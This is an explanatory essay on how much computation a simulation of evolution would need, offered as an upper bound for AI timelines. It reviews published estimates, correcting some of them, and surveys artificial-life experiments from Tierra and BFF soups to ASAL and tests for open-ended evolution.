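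For the atmosphere, Ahuja and Schmidt used a model that ran on the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They assumed the whole machine would run for as long as the simulated history, which they noted overstates the requirement. Their own inputs give a better estimate. Simulating one day of weather took about 4 × 10^16 FLOP and finished in 1,518 seconds, 57 times faster than real time. Running the model in real time would spread that computation over the 86,400 seconds in a day, which requires about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, almost the same as the figure for Minecraft.

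Much larger machines now compute the weather. Sempere mentions one that cost £1.2 billion and performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Even if it needed a second to simulate a second of weather, which would make it too slow to forecast anything, simulating 10^16 seconds would take 6 × 10^32 FLOP. That is still less than a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor.

The model takes little compute because it divides the air into very large cells. Even a global model with cells a kilometre across contains no trees, burrows, puddles or food for a worm. A rough calculation of the compute needed for smaller cells can start with a layer 10 metres deep over the whole surface of the Earth, made up of soil, water and the air just above them. The calculation assumes that the program spends 1,000 FLOP on each cell at each update, and that cells a metre wide are updated ten times a second. Smaller cells need more frequent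 updates because anything moving through them crosses them sooner.

| Width of each cell | Number of cells | Updates per second | World FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 5 × 10^15 | 10 | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^35 |
| 10 centimetres | 5 × 10^18 | 100 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^39 |
| 1 centimetre | 5 × 10^21 | 1,000 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^43 |
| 1 millimetre | 5 × 10^24 | 10,000 | 5 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^47 |

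Making the cells ten times narrower multiplies their number by 1,000 and the updates each one needs by ten, so the total computation grows ten-thousandfold. Simulating the world starts to take more computation than simulating the brains in Cotra's estimate when the cells are about 5 centimetres wide. Cells that size are fine enough to represent a boulder but much too coarse for a worm a millimetre long. The starting numbers are invented, but changing them by a factor of ten would change the 5-centimetre figure by less than a factor of two.

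A sensible designer wouldn't use cells of one size everywhere. The program could use tenth-of-a-millimetre cells in the cubic millimetre around each worm and much larger ones elsewhere. On the same assumptions, those 1,000 small cells take

1,000 cells × 100,000 updates a second × 1,000 FLOP = 10^11 FLOP/s

This is the same as the graphics card per worm, which suggests that one card could simulate about enough grains and drops for a worm to push against, but nothing as small as a bacterium. Concentrating the detail around the animals therefore brings the total back to 10^48 FLOP unless there are fewer animals.

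### Estimates from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil tried to avoid the choice of detail altogether. He treated the Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy and asked how many operations it could have performed. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his reasoning, which begins with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year, roughly the sunlight that the planet absorbs. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

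energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, the minimum is 3 × 10^-23 joules. Dividing the yearly energy by this gives about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

- Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude.
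- Real physical systems work far above the Landauer limit, which removes four or five.
- Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution, which removes another two or three.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, a hundred times warmer than 3 K, which removes two.

Together these remove between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Over a billion years, the total is 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP, and Erdil's figure of 10^45 is towards the upper end. Ahuja and Schmidt found this approach more convincing than Cotra's as an upper bound, partly because the energy supply is known fairly well.

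They then tried to narrow the range by using people as a standard of efficiency. A typical joule of sunlight surely does less information processing than a joule used by a human brain, since much of the sunlight only warms air and rock. Converting all the energy into FLOP at the brain's rate should therefore give a safe upper bound. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet behind the estimate, describes two versions. One divides the Earth's energy by the energy a brain uses per FLOP, and the other by the energy the whole body uses per FLOP. The upper bounds were 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the body, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

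These totals are hard to reproduce. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and at 10^15 FLOP/s that makes 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. A billion years of the energy budget is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the brain version should give

4 × 10^33 J ÷ 2 × 10^-14 J per FLOP = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

The body uses about five times as much power as the brain, so the estimate based on the body should be 4 × 10^46. Both results are more than two million times larger than the published ones. Uncertainty about the brain's speed doesn't explain the difference, because even the lowest estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt cite, 10^12 FLOP/s, would close only about half of the gap. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

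The correction matters because they concluded that sunlight could justify a tighter ceiling than Cotra's, and with the recomputed figures it can't. If the brains in Cotra's estimate were as efficient as ours, 10^41 FLOP would have used about one two-millionth of the energy that the Earth received, so energy is far from being the limiting factor. The recomputed brain version also agrees well with Erdil. Reducing 2 × 10^47 by the two or three orders of magnitude he allows for energy that does nothing for evolution gives 2 × 10^44 to 2 × 10^45 FLOP.

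But 10^45 is a limit on how much computation the Earth could have performed, and a designer needs to know how much it would take to simulate the Earth. Simulating a process can take far more computation than the process performs. Ahuja and Schmidt recognise this, and say that simulating the Earth might need more energy than the Earth receives.

A glass of water shows how large the difference can be. It contains about 8 × 10^24 molecules. A program that tracks each molecule has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) because the atoms vibrate quickly. At 100 FLOP per molecule per step, simulating one second takes about 8 × 10^41 FLOP, eight times the evolution anchor, while the real glass uses no energy. The 10^45 figure can therefore be a sound limit on the information processing that happened on Earth and still be far too small an estimate of the computation needed to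 simulate the Earth closely.

### Counting every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes to the other extreme and counts atoms. It argues that when a child learns, each computation in the brain can improve the brain, so it makes sense to count those computations and ignore the heart and the gut. Evolution, however, improves DNA. An animal's thoughts affect the success of its DNA only by helping the animal survive and reproduce, and its heartbeat does the same. Meandering Moose concludes that neurons should get no special treatment, and that a true upper bound has to include all organisms and their surroundings down to the molecules.

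This is a good objection to treating the brain count as the whole of evolution's work, but it doesn't show that every other process must be simulated in as much detail as the DNA. A heart affects selection by pumping blood at a certain rate and sometimes failing, and a few equations can reproduce that without simulating any molecules.

The calculation takes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, and multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. With one operation per atom per second, the total is

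10^10 × 10^28 × 10^6 × 1 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The original gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but neither figure follows from these inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt corrected the number of operations to 10^60 and took the atom count to be a typing error. The correction reduces the gap between this estimate and Cotra's from about 30 orders of magnitude to 19.

Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that the factor of a million is unexplained. It brings the total to 10^44 atoms, or about 10^18 kilograms of matter. That is more than enough for every living thing, but it is only about a fifth of the mass of the atmosphere and less than a thousandth of the mass of the oceans. The larger problem is the assumption of one operation per atom per second, which both Meandering Moose and Ahuja and Schmidt consider much too low. With femtosecond steps, even one operation per atom per step raises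 the total to 10^75 FLOP, and 100 operations raise it to 10^77. So 10^60 FLOP is too few for the molecular simulation it is meant to cover. It is probably also far more than evolution needs, since human intelligence is unlikely to have depended on every vibration of every water molecule.

### When a cost can serve as a ceiling

The computation a simulation requires is an upper bound on the computation needed for intelligence only if we know the simulation would produce intelligence. Better methods could then only lower the figure. If we don't know whether the simulation would work, the figure is only the computation needed to run the experiment. So adding an environment that takes little computation to the estimate for brains doesn't make 10^41 an upper bound. Five per cent more computation is enough to simulate an environment, but we don't know whether intelligence would evolve in it.

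The same point holds for probabilities. Someone who thinks that a simulation at a given level of detail has a 90 per cent chance of working should be at least 90 per cent confident that the computation it uses is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a 30 per cent chance of working to a world with 10-centimetre cells, 60 per cent to one with millimetre cells around the animals, and 95 per cent to one with molecules. The first takes little more computation than the brains alone, the second about 10^48 FLOP, and the third more than 10^75. A reader who wants a ceiling from simulated evolution that is 90 per cent likely to be enough then has to use the third figure, even though they think 10^48 FLOP would probably be enough. The ceiling is so high because the reader is unsure whether the coarser worlds would work, so an experiment that raised confidence in them would lower it.

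Adding six orders of magnitude to the anchor would barely change Cotra's overall forecast of when AI will arrive, because the anchor has only 10 per cent of the weight. Sempere thought most readers should change their views by somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent. But he cared about the anchor as a fallback, since people could still do what evolution did even if every cleverer method failed. Six extra orders of magnitude could delay that fallback by decades or longer.

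Sempere proposed finding the coarsest world that could be expected to produce intelligent life under natural selection, then estimating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt tried this and gave up after about 20 hours. They spent roughly five of those hours on the computation estimate, hoping to scale up from existing simulators. But simulating the Earth would involve far more interacting parts than any current simulator handles, and they couldn't tell how the computation would grow with the number of interactions. There is also no figure for the natural world to start from, because it did not come about through countable operations.

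They spent the other 15 hours or so looking for the least detailed world that would be adequate. One idea was to include only as much detail as humans, or whichever human ancestor had the sharpest senses, could detect. That would set a definite limit, but it would leave out microbes, which are invisible to us and still shaped our evolution, by causing disease for example. Reducing the detail might also disturb the weather, the climate or the composition of the air in ways that somebody would have to correct.

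Making the world smaller raised similar problems. Ahuja and Schmidt considered an isolated dome, but conditions inside a dome depend on what happens outside it. They also considered a planet with a smaller radius, which would have fewer kinds of habitat. A designer might compensate by changing the habitats more often, but nobody knows how often or how drastically they would need to change. Skipping long periods in which little changed would save time, but only if the designer could tell which periods contributed nothing to intelligence. A smaller world also holds fewer organisms, so fewer mutations arise in each generation. If rare mutations limited the pace of evolution, a world a tenth of the size might have to run ten times as long, which would cancel the saving in computation.

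## Where would the simulation start, and what would have to be specified by hand?

If a simulation starts from lifeless chemistry, everything has to evolve, and the computer has to simulate more than four billion years of history. Starting from animals with nerves skips most of that time, but the designer has to supply the genes, bodies and neurons that had evolved by then. The table compares four starting points.

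| Starting point | When Earth reached it | What already exists | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | By 4.4 billion years ago, when there was liquid water | Atoms, molecules, sources of energy | The rules of chemistry and a mixture of ingredients |
| First self-replicators | Probably before 4.2 billion years ago | Something that copies itself, with occasional errors | A replicator, or rules under which one can arise |
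| Animals with simple nervous systems | About 600 million years ago | Cells, genes, growing bodies, muscles, senses, neurons | The first animals, a model of the neuron and an encoding |
| Ready-made neural networks | Never | Brains that can already learn | The network, its learning rule and a body |

### Replaying Earth or finding a good kind of start

A designer who wanted to replay Earth's history would need Earth's exact starting state, including which molecules were in which pond, and no rock has preserved that. *Emergence, Construction, or Unlikely?* (2023) argues that chance probably had its greatest influence at life's beginning, so it may be impossible to work out how life began. But it also suggests that people might create conditions in which life arises easily, even if it rarely arises on planets.

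Somebody who wants intelligence, and not a second Earth, needs only a *kind* of start that often leads to it. A great many exact states might qualify. The difficulty is knowing that a given kind does. The natural test is to run it many times with different random details and count the successes. For the appearance of self-copying programs, researchers have done this a thousand times over. For intelligence there is only one completed run, on Earth, which can't show how often that kind of start works. (Whether Earth's conditions were unusually favourable is a further question.)

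### Starting from chemistry

With chemistry the designer has the least to invent, because physicists already know the rules that atoms follow. The trouble is the computation. A droplet the size of a small cell, about a femtolitre, contains some 3 × 10^10 water molecules. At the rate used earlier for the glass of water, 100 FLOP per molecule every femtosecond, it takes 3 × 10^27 FLOP to simulate the droplet for one second. Simulating it for 500 million years, roughly the time life had to appear, takes

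3 × 10^27 FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^43 FLOP

This is 500 times the evolution anchor, for one droplet, and the early Earth had rather more than one.

Damer (2011), in *The EvoGrid*, tried to shorten the search. His system simulates the motions of individual atoms in very small volumes for very short times. A program scores each run, for instance by the number of molecules that have formed or the size of the largest, and uses high-scoring results as the starting points for more runs. In one experiment, the largest molecule reached a size of four and stayed there. In another, a single frame of the simulation contained 102 molecules. Damer planned for later systems to progress from small clusters of molecules to catalysts, then to cell-like structures. He classed a complete origin of life as "very long term".

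The scoring saves time, but it adds a kind of selection that the chemistry on Earth didn't have. The designer also has to choose a score that rises as the mixture gets closer to life. The presence of large molecules is an unreliable measure, because a mixture can also gain them by turning into tar.

How much help would the chemistry need? Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, approached this by asking how much information it takes to describe a minimal cell. His answer is about 10^9 bits. Nearly all of that comes from the size of a computer model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, whose compressed code takes up about 140 megabytes. The bacterium's genome contributes only about 10^6 bits. If chemistry had 500 million years, it needed to accumulate

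10^9 bits ÷ (5 × 10^8 years) = 2 bits a year

That sounds easy. Endres estimates that useful molecules in the prebiotic mixture could have supplied about 100 bits a second, so nearly all of it could have gone to waste. But his calculation assumes that the gains are kept. If the process moves at 2 bits a year and keeps reversing direction at random, most of its progress cancels out. The time it takes is then

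time = (bits needed)² ÷ (2 × speed² × time between reversals)

With a year between reversals, the process would take about 10^17 years, roughly ten million times the age of the universe. To finish in 500 million years, it would have to keep moving in one direction for 250 million years at a stretch. Endres concludes that a purely random soup loses too much, and that some physical structure must have protected and reused the helpful molecules before Darwinian evolution began.

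Endres calls his estimates crude, and the figure of 10^9 bits is the weakest of them. It is the size of software written to imitate a modern bacterium, whereas the first thing able to evolve was presumably much simpler. He mentions 10^5 to 10^6 bits as a lower bound that covers only a cell's decision-making. Even at 10^6 bits and the same speed, the random process with yearly reversals would take about 10^11 years, nine times the age of the universe. A smaller first cell would therefore still leave the random process too slow, though the first replicator might not have needed to be a cell.

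A designer could store the 10^9 bits describing a cell in 125 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. That is trivial compared with waiting for a cell to arise, but knowing what to store is harder. Endres notes that biologists stripped the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 down to 473 genes, and the functions of 149 of them are still unknown.

### Starting from self-replicators

A designer can skip the chemistry by writing the first replicator by hand, as the makers of the artificial worlds Tierra and Avida did. Even this is sometimes unnecessary, since *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) showed that self-copying programs can arise from random code.

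Most of the experiments use BFF, an extended version of a deliberately minimal programming language. A "soup" contains 131,072 programs, each a tape of 64 random bytes. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions. Some move two pointers, called heads, along the tape. Others raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one head to the other, or mark the ends of a loop. The value zero lets a loop end, and the remaining values do nothing.

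In each round, the computer pairs up programs at random, joins each pair into a tape of 128 bytes and runs it. Instructions and data share the tape, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The computer then cuts the tape in half and puts both halves back in the soup. If a program happens to contain a loop that copies it byte by byte over its partner, there are two copies of it after the cut. If the copies kept doubling, 17 doublings would fill the soup. One replicator that arose copied itself backwards, which worked because its code was a palindrome.

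Nothing in the soup rewards copying, yet replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then changed the set-up to find out where the replicators came from:

- Without random mutations, and with a fixed sequence of pairings, about 50 per cent of runs ended in a takeover.
- When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, only 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, so the original random bytes rarely contained a successful replicator.
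- When they added one hand-written replicator to a fresh soup, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs.

The hand-written replicator has a low success rate because half the time it is the second program on the joined tape, and the first program may destroy it before it runs. A designer who starts with replicators should therefore start with several. If each of ten replicators had an independent 22 per cent chance of taking over, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one did.

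The experiments also take very little computation. If every program is in one pair per round, a full run has about 10^9 pairings, each running for at most 8,192 steps. The total is fewer than 10^13 steps, about 28 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

But this depends heavily on the language, and it isn't enough that the language can express a replicator. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. Replicators also arose in the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, where early ones often gave way to others that used a faster copying command. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write is 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator, but none arose there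 either, although replicators spread readily when the team put one in. Length is a plausible reason, since a particular byte turns up about once in 256 random tries, while a particular string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10^60.

### How much did the soup itself contribute?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. A follow-up from the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on this. In 2024 the team could see a replicator only once it had spread through the soup. For the follow-up, they built a detector for single replicators, which runs a program repeatedly alongside random partners and checks whether enough of its bytes survive. This let them compare the soup with the much simpler method of generating random programs and testing each one.

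| How the programs arise | Average number tested to find one replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs, as in the soup | 5 × 10^6 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 2.9 × 10^7 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 × 10^6 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 4.5 × 10^5 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 9.4 × 10^4 |

The soup beats uniformly random bytes by a factor of six. But someone who simply makes half the bytes instructions does ten times better than the soup. The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the heads to start exactly one program apart, ready to copy. With that change, the search needs 53 times fewer programs than the soup. (Knierim and colleagues give the advantage as about 25 times, which is roughly what one gets by counting pairings instead of programs.)

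Making a whole new program arguably introduces far more novelty than a pairing does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing each byte with a probability of only 1 in 200. With the best of the distributions above, this method needed 1.9 × 10^6 programs, still fewer than the soup. With uniformly random bytes, it needed 9.5 × 10^8, or 190 times as many as the soup. So small random changes beat the soup only when somebody who knows what a replicator looks like has chosen the distribution of bytes.

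Once a replicator appears, it still needs the soup to start evolving, because a program that only mutates on its own has nowhere to put copies of itself. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far copied fragments could combine into longer ones, replicators still appeared but didn't take over. The 2024 finding that no one has to write the first replicator still holds, but interaction between programs is not an especially powerful way to find it, at least in BFF.

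The second and last rows of the table are the most useful comparison for initial conditions. Changing the mix of bytes made the search 300 times faster without extra computing power, but choosing the mix required someone who already knew the goal. People know what a self-copying loop requires, but nobody can yet list the equivalent requirements for the ancestors of an intelligent animal.

BFF also gives its programs much of what they need to replicate. One instruction copies a byte, whereas a living cell needs a large set of molecules to copy its DNA. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata as having fairly simple rules for the world and a replicator that carries its own construction machinery. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that BFF has a fixed interpreter,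 the program that carries out the instructions. The basic meaning of the code therefore can't evolve. In cells it can, at least in principle, because the molecules that read the genes are products of genes.

### Starting from animals with simple nervous systems

The first neurons appeared something like 3.6 billion years after the first replicators. A designer who starts with worms avoids computing those years, but has to find substitutes for what they produced. Muscles and guts are fairly easy to replace with something crude, but the range of new brains that mutation could produce from the old ones is much harder to replace.

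Jennifer Lin objected to Cotra's forecast. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her argument, rerunning evolution requires a "search space" of brain architectures, the set of all designs the process could try. Lin thinks evolution's space was much larger than the space of 2020's AI algorithms, in ways that people don't know how to specify. In brains, signals run backwards as well as forwards, the rules for updating the network's state are more complicated, and the architecture can change during an animal's life. According to the contest judges' summary in *a review of the bio anchors report*, nobody knows how to specify a space that a computer can search efficiently and that contains something capable of reaching general intelligence.

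It is easy to meet either requirement alone. A space of a hundred designs is quick to search but probably contains nothing intelligent, while the space of all possible networks surely contains something intelligent but is far too large to search. Lin suggested that an exhaustive search might at least give an upper bound on the computation, but that bound would be of little help even for the worm *C. elegans*. Its 302 neurons allow 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible one-way connections. If each is either present or absent, there are 2^90,902 wiring diagrams, or about 10^27,000. Using a single FLOP on each would exceed the evolution anchor by roughly 27,000 orders of magnitude.

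Evolution searched over genomes, which hold instructions for growing a brain, rather than over individual wiring diagrams. The human genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, while a human brain has something like 10^14 synapses, so the genome can't contain a separate entry for each synapse and has to reuse instructions. How the genome encodes the brain therefore matters as much as the size of the search space.

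### Why the encoding decides which mutations help

Suppose the creatures on the pellet field have a wheel on each side, and that faster creatures would reach more food. In one encoding, the genome has a separate number for the power of each wheel. A mutation that strengthens only the left wheel makes the creature drive in circles and starve. To go faster in a straight line, a creature needs matching changes to both numbers at once. If each change occurs in one birth in 1,000, both occur together in one birth in a million. With 1,000 births per generation, a faster creature would take about 1,000 generations to appear.

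In another encoding, a single number sets the power of both wheels, so the same improvement takes one mutation and appears about once per generation. The creatures, the field and the fitness function are unchanged. The only difference is the assumption, built into the encoding, that the two sides should match.

That assumption can also do harm. Suppose the food moves to the edge of a round pond, where a creature that always curves left can eat without steering. With separate numbers, one mutation produces such a creature, but with a shared number no mutation can, because no genome describes it. An encoding therefore determines which creatures are possible as well as how many mutations separate them, and one that works well in one world may not in another.

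Eric Baum's point about the organisation of the genome therefore matters a lot to anyone starting with worms. If that organisation makes useful changes more likely, encoding the genome as a plain list of numbers loses one of evolution's main achievements. There is good biological evidence that genomes are organised this way. Biologists have, for example, made extra eyes grow on the legs and wings of fruit flies by switching on a single gene there. The fly's genome evidently contains something like a command for "build an eye", so a mutation can move or repeat the whole organ without it having to evolve again.

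The designer may not have to evolve the genome's organisation from scratch, because programmers can write encodings that repeat parts, mirror them or grow them step by step. They can also use a different search space from evolution's, as long as it contains an intelligent design that the search can reach. Lin's objection is strongest against the assumption that 10^41 FLOP would be enough with whatever encoding the programmers happen to choose. In the wheel example, a poor choice of encoding made the wait 1,000 times longer, even though the trait depends on only two numbers.

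### Starting with hand-made animals and ready-made minds

In *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, Hahm (2022) accepts that the designer must set many things by hand and proposes principles for doing so. The paper describes no experiment, so these are design arguments, but they show how long the list of things to specify becomes.

His world is made of "atoms", which can be as large as the small blocks of a video game. Creatures eat them to maintain their bodies, grow and produce offspring, and return them to the world when they die. Body parts with a special function take more atoms than plain tissue. An eye cell might need two red atoms and two green ones, so a parent has to eat those before it can have a child with that cell. The designer has to program each kind of sense separately, because a simulation contains no light, sound or smell unless somebody adds them.

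Because there is no fitness score, the first creatures need the ability and the drive to reproduce, or evolution stops in the first generation. Hahm also thinks hunger is probably essential, since a creature without it would use up its energy and die. A suitable ancestor might have a body that can move, a sense of touch or a small eye, a simple gut and a way to reproduce without a mate.

The world should be closed and its resources limited. Hahm argues that creatures on an endless plain could move on whenever food ran out and would have no reason to become more capable, whereas in a confined space they have to compete. Rivals keep improving, while a fixed danger loses its effect once some species adapts to it. This is a sensible argument for competition, although the winners need not be the intelligent ones. Hahm acknowledges part of this problem, warning that without limits on energy the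 world would fill up with simple creatures that only reproduce.

His proposal avoids Lin's objection by fixing the basic design of the mind in advance. Every creature runs an existing AGI framework, a general-purpose AI program. Evolution adjusts the creature's body, the program's settings, and possibly parts of the program's structure, such as memory. Hahm wants the settings to be flexible but warns that too many options could waste computation on creatures whose minds and bodies don't fit together.

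So although his creatures resemble simple animals, their minds are closer to the ready-made networks in the last row of the first table. A designer who starts with such networks can also include a learning rule that evolution took a very long time to produce, or never produced. Gregor and Besse's world of small neural networks starts at a similar point, though without ready-made organisms.

Starting with ready-made software removes the most computation, but the software may lack something that later mutations can't add. If the software is already capable of general intelligence, evolution is only tuning it, and the designer has solved the hard part by other means.

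### Letting a computer search for the start

If nobody knows which starting conditions are good, a computer could try many of them. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAL, a system that does this for small artificial worlds. The researcher first picks a *substrate*, a family of simulations that differ in their starting states, their rules or both. In one substrate, Lenia, 45 numbers set the rules and 3,072 set the starting pattern. ASAL runs a simulation, turns the result into an image and gives it to a foundation model, a large neural network trained on a broad range of data. The main model used is CLIP, which measures how similar two images are, or how well an image matches a phrase.

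ASAL can use these measurements to search for a world that matches a description. When Kumar and colleagues asked for "one cell" followed by "two cells", it found rules under which a blob divides. It can also collect worlds that look as different from one another as possible. In Lenia, this search found previously unseen patterns that resemble cells under a microscope. Finally, ASAL can search for worlds that keep changing. It compares each image with the most similar earlier image from the same run and selects worlds where the two still look different.

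Kumar and colleagues searched for lasting novelty in a family of 262,144 simple grid worlds, which is small enough to test completely. Conway's Game of Life, a member of the family famous for producing complicated patterns from a few rules, ranked in the top 5 per cent. This suggests that their measure of novelty captures something people also find interesting. The researchers didn't attempt the same search in Lenia because, in early tests, novelty seemed hard to sustain there.

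None of this shows that a computer can find a start that leads to intelligence. ASAL scores worlds by how they look, and a blob that divides on screen need not have genes, pass on mutations or compete with other blobs. It measures novelty with a network trained on human images, so it could miss a creature that behaves cleverly but looks dull. The researcher still chooses the substrate, and Kumar and colleagues found that when a search for a described world failed, the substrate often seemed unable to produce it. They hope that better substrates and more computation will eventually allow searches for worlds that go from cells in a primordial soup to an alien civilisation. In a successor, ASAL++, a foundation model proposes new targets as the simulation develops. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced ASAL++, lists three remaining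 problems: the biases of foundation models, the limits of the substrates and the computation required.

Computation would be a serious obstacle. ASAL has to run each world to judge it, which is practical when runs are short. If each run took as much computation as the evolution anchor, testing 262,144 starting points would take about 3 × 10^46 FLOP. A search could stop unpromising runs early, but only if some visible early feature predicted intelligence much later. On Earth, the first three billion years or so produced mostly microbes, and it is hard to say what an image model would have detected in them.

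## How far have simulated evolutions got, and why did they stop?

Simulated evolutions have produced parasites, swimming bodies and creatures that flock and flee, but nothing with the general intelligence of even a simple vertebrate. In many of them, new adaptations come quickly at first and then almost stop. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is too little computation, too simple a world, an encoding that can't describe anything better, or something nobody has yet included.

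### Parasites in a computer's memory

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms are short machine-code programs that share a block of computer memory. Ray wrote the first one by hand in 80 instructions. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a free block of memory and copies itself there. Random bit flips mutate the programs. When the memory is full, a routine named the reaper removes old and defective programs to make room.

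Tierra does not score its programs. A program leaves more descendants if it copies itself faster, or if it gets another program to do the copying. Parasites soon appeared that had lost the copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. Hyper-parasites then evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray (1995) describes one that differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs this hyper-parasite's copying code, the code jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The code there measures the hyper-parasite again and overwrites the location and size stored in the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

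Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved later, followed by cheats that inserted themselves between the members of a group and briefly took control. Nobody planned these strategies, but they are all ways of getting code copied, and Tierra's memory contains little else for a program to perceive, use or work out. Avida, a related platform for experiments on digital evolution, puts such programs on a grid where each interacts only with its neighbours.

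### Bodies, brains and fights

Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. The genome describes the body and the network that drives its muscles. It can describe a part once and repeat it, so one mutation may change every leg. In separate runs, Sims selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following, and competing for a green cube (*Evolved Virtual Creatures*). Each population had several hundred creatures, and a Connection Machine CM-5 supercomputer ran the tests.

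Some of the swimmers look remarkably lifelike, but others exploited bugs in the simulation. In a remark that Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming, Sims warned that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any such bugs. This makes it harder to save compute by simplifying the physics, because each simplification could let creatures gain energy from nothing or move without using any. Sims's runs also had a natural end, because they selected creatures for how well they swam, and once a creature swam well there was little left to select for.

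Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger introduced in 1994, has no such score. Its creatures can move, turn, eat, mate and attack one another. Each is controlled by a neural network whose wiring depends on its genes, and sees a picture of the world that the computer draws from its point of view. *An Artificial Life System and Computational Ecology*, Yaeger's page on the project, lists flocking, foraging and avoiding attack among the behaviours that emerged. But selection didn't steadily push the creatures towards greater complexity. In *How Evolution Guides Complexity*, Yaeger (2009) found support for the view that selection has a direction at any given time, but that the direction can change.

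Geb, by Alastair Channon, looks plainer and has had far more scrutiny. Up to 400 organisms live on a flat grid, each with a neural network of at most 20 neurons. The genome is a list of growth rules. Each rule replaces a neuron with none, one or two new ones and specifies their connections. When several rules could apply, the program uses the closest match, and the others stay in the genome as spares. Almost all selection comes from the other organisms, which can kill or mate. Channon saw them follow, fight, flee and mimic one another, though he admits it is hard to tell what later organisms are doing.

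More recent work has added better senses and clearer records of ancestry. In *What if Eye...?* (2025), genes set the shape, position, optics and light receptors of a creature's eyes, and each creature also learns during its life. The creatures evolve to do one of three visual tasks, such as getting through a maze-like space without hitting anything. The search is much richer than Sims's, but the tasks are still fixed.

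de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, studied a world without tasks, the Tree of Life Simulation. Random agents keep appearing in the middle of a 50-by-50 grid until some manage to reproduce, usually within a few hundred steps. An agent has heritable numbers for traits such as speed, lifespan and energy storage, plus sensors that detect other agents whose traits fall within a certain range. It tries to eat everything it detects in its own cell and succeeds if it has more energy. The population splits into branches that look like species. The open question is whether the branching leads anywhere.

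### How researchers test for continuing novelty

Counting new genomes isn't enough, because mutation produces them endlessly even if none is useful. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) introduced a measure based on persistence. The researcher chooses a type of component, such as genes, whole genomes or species. In the simplest version, each component's *activity* is the number of time steps it has existed, and drops to zero if the component disappears. Total activity is the sum over all components.

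Suppose that at step 1,000, gene A has been present throughout, gene B has been present for 100 steps, and gene C has died out after 500 steps. Extinct genes count as zero, so the total number of steps is 1,000 + 100 + 0 = 1,100. In a healthy evolving system, useful components accumulate and the total keeps rising.

But a gene can also last a long time by luck. Researchers therefore run a neutral copy, or *shadow*, next to the real simulation. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies. The shadow has the same mutation rate and as many births and deaths, but no natural selection, so any activity in the real run beyond the shadow's is evidence of adaptation.

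Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, sorted evolving systems into three classes. Class 1 has no adaptive activity, class 2 has a limited amount, and in class 3 it grows without limit while new useful components keep arriving. They tested Echo, a world by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo stayed in class 1 or 2 over the whole workable range of mutation rates, interaction rates and the resources agents needed to stay alive. The record of fossil families from about the last 540 million years was in class 3.

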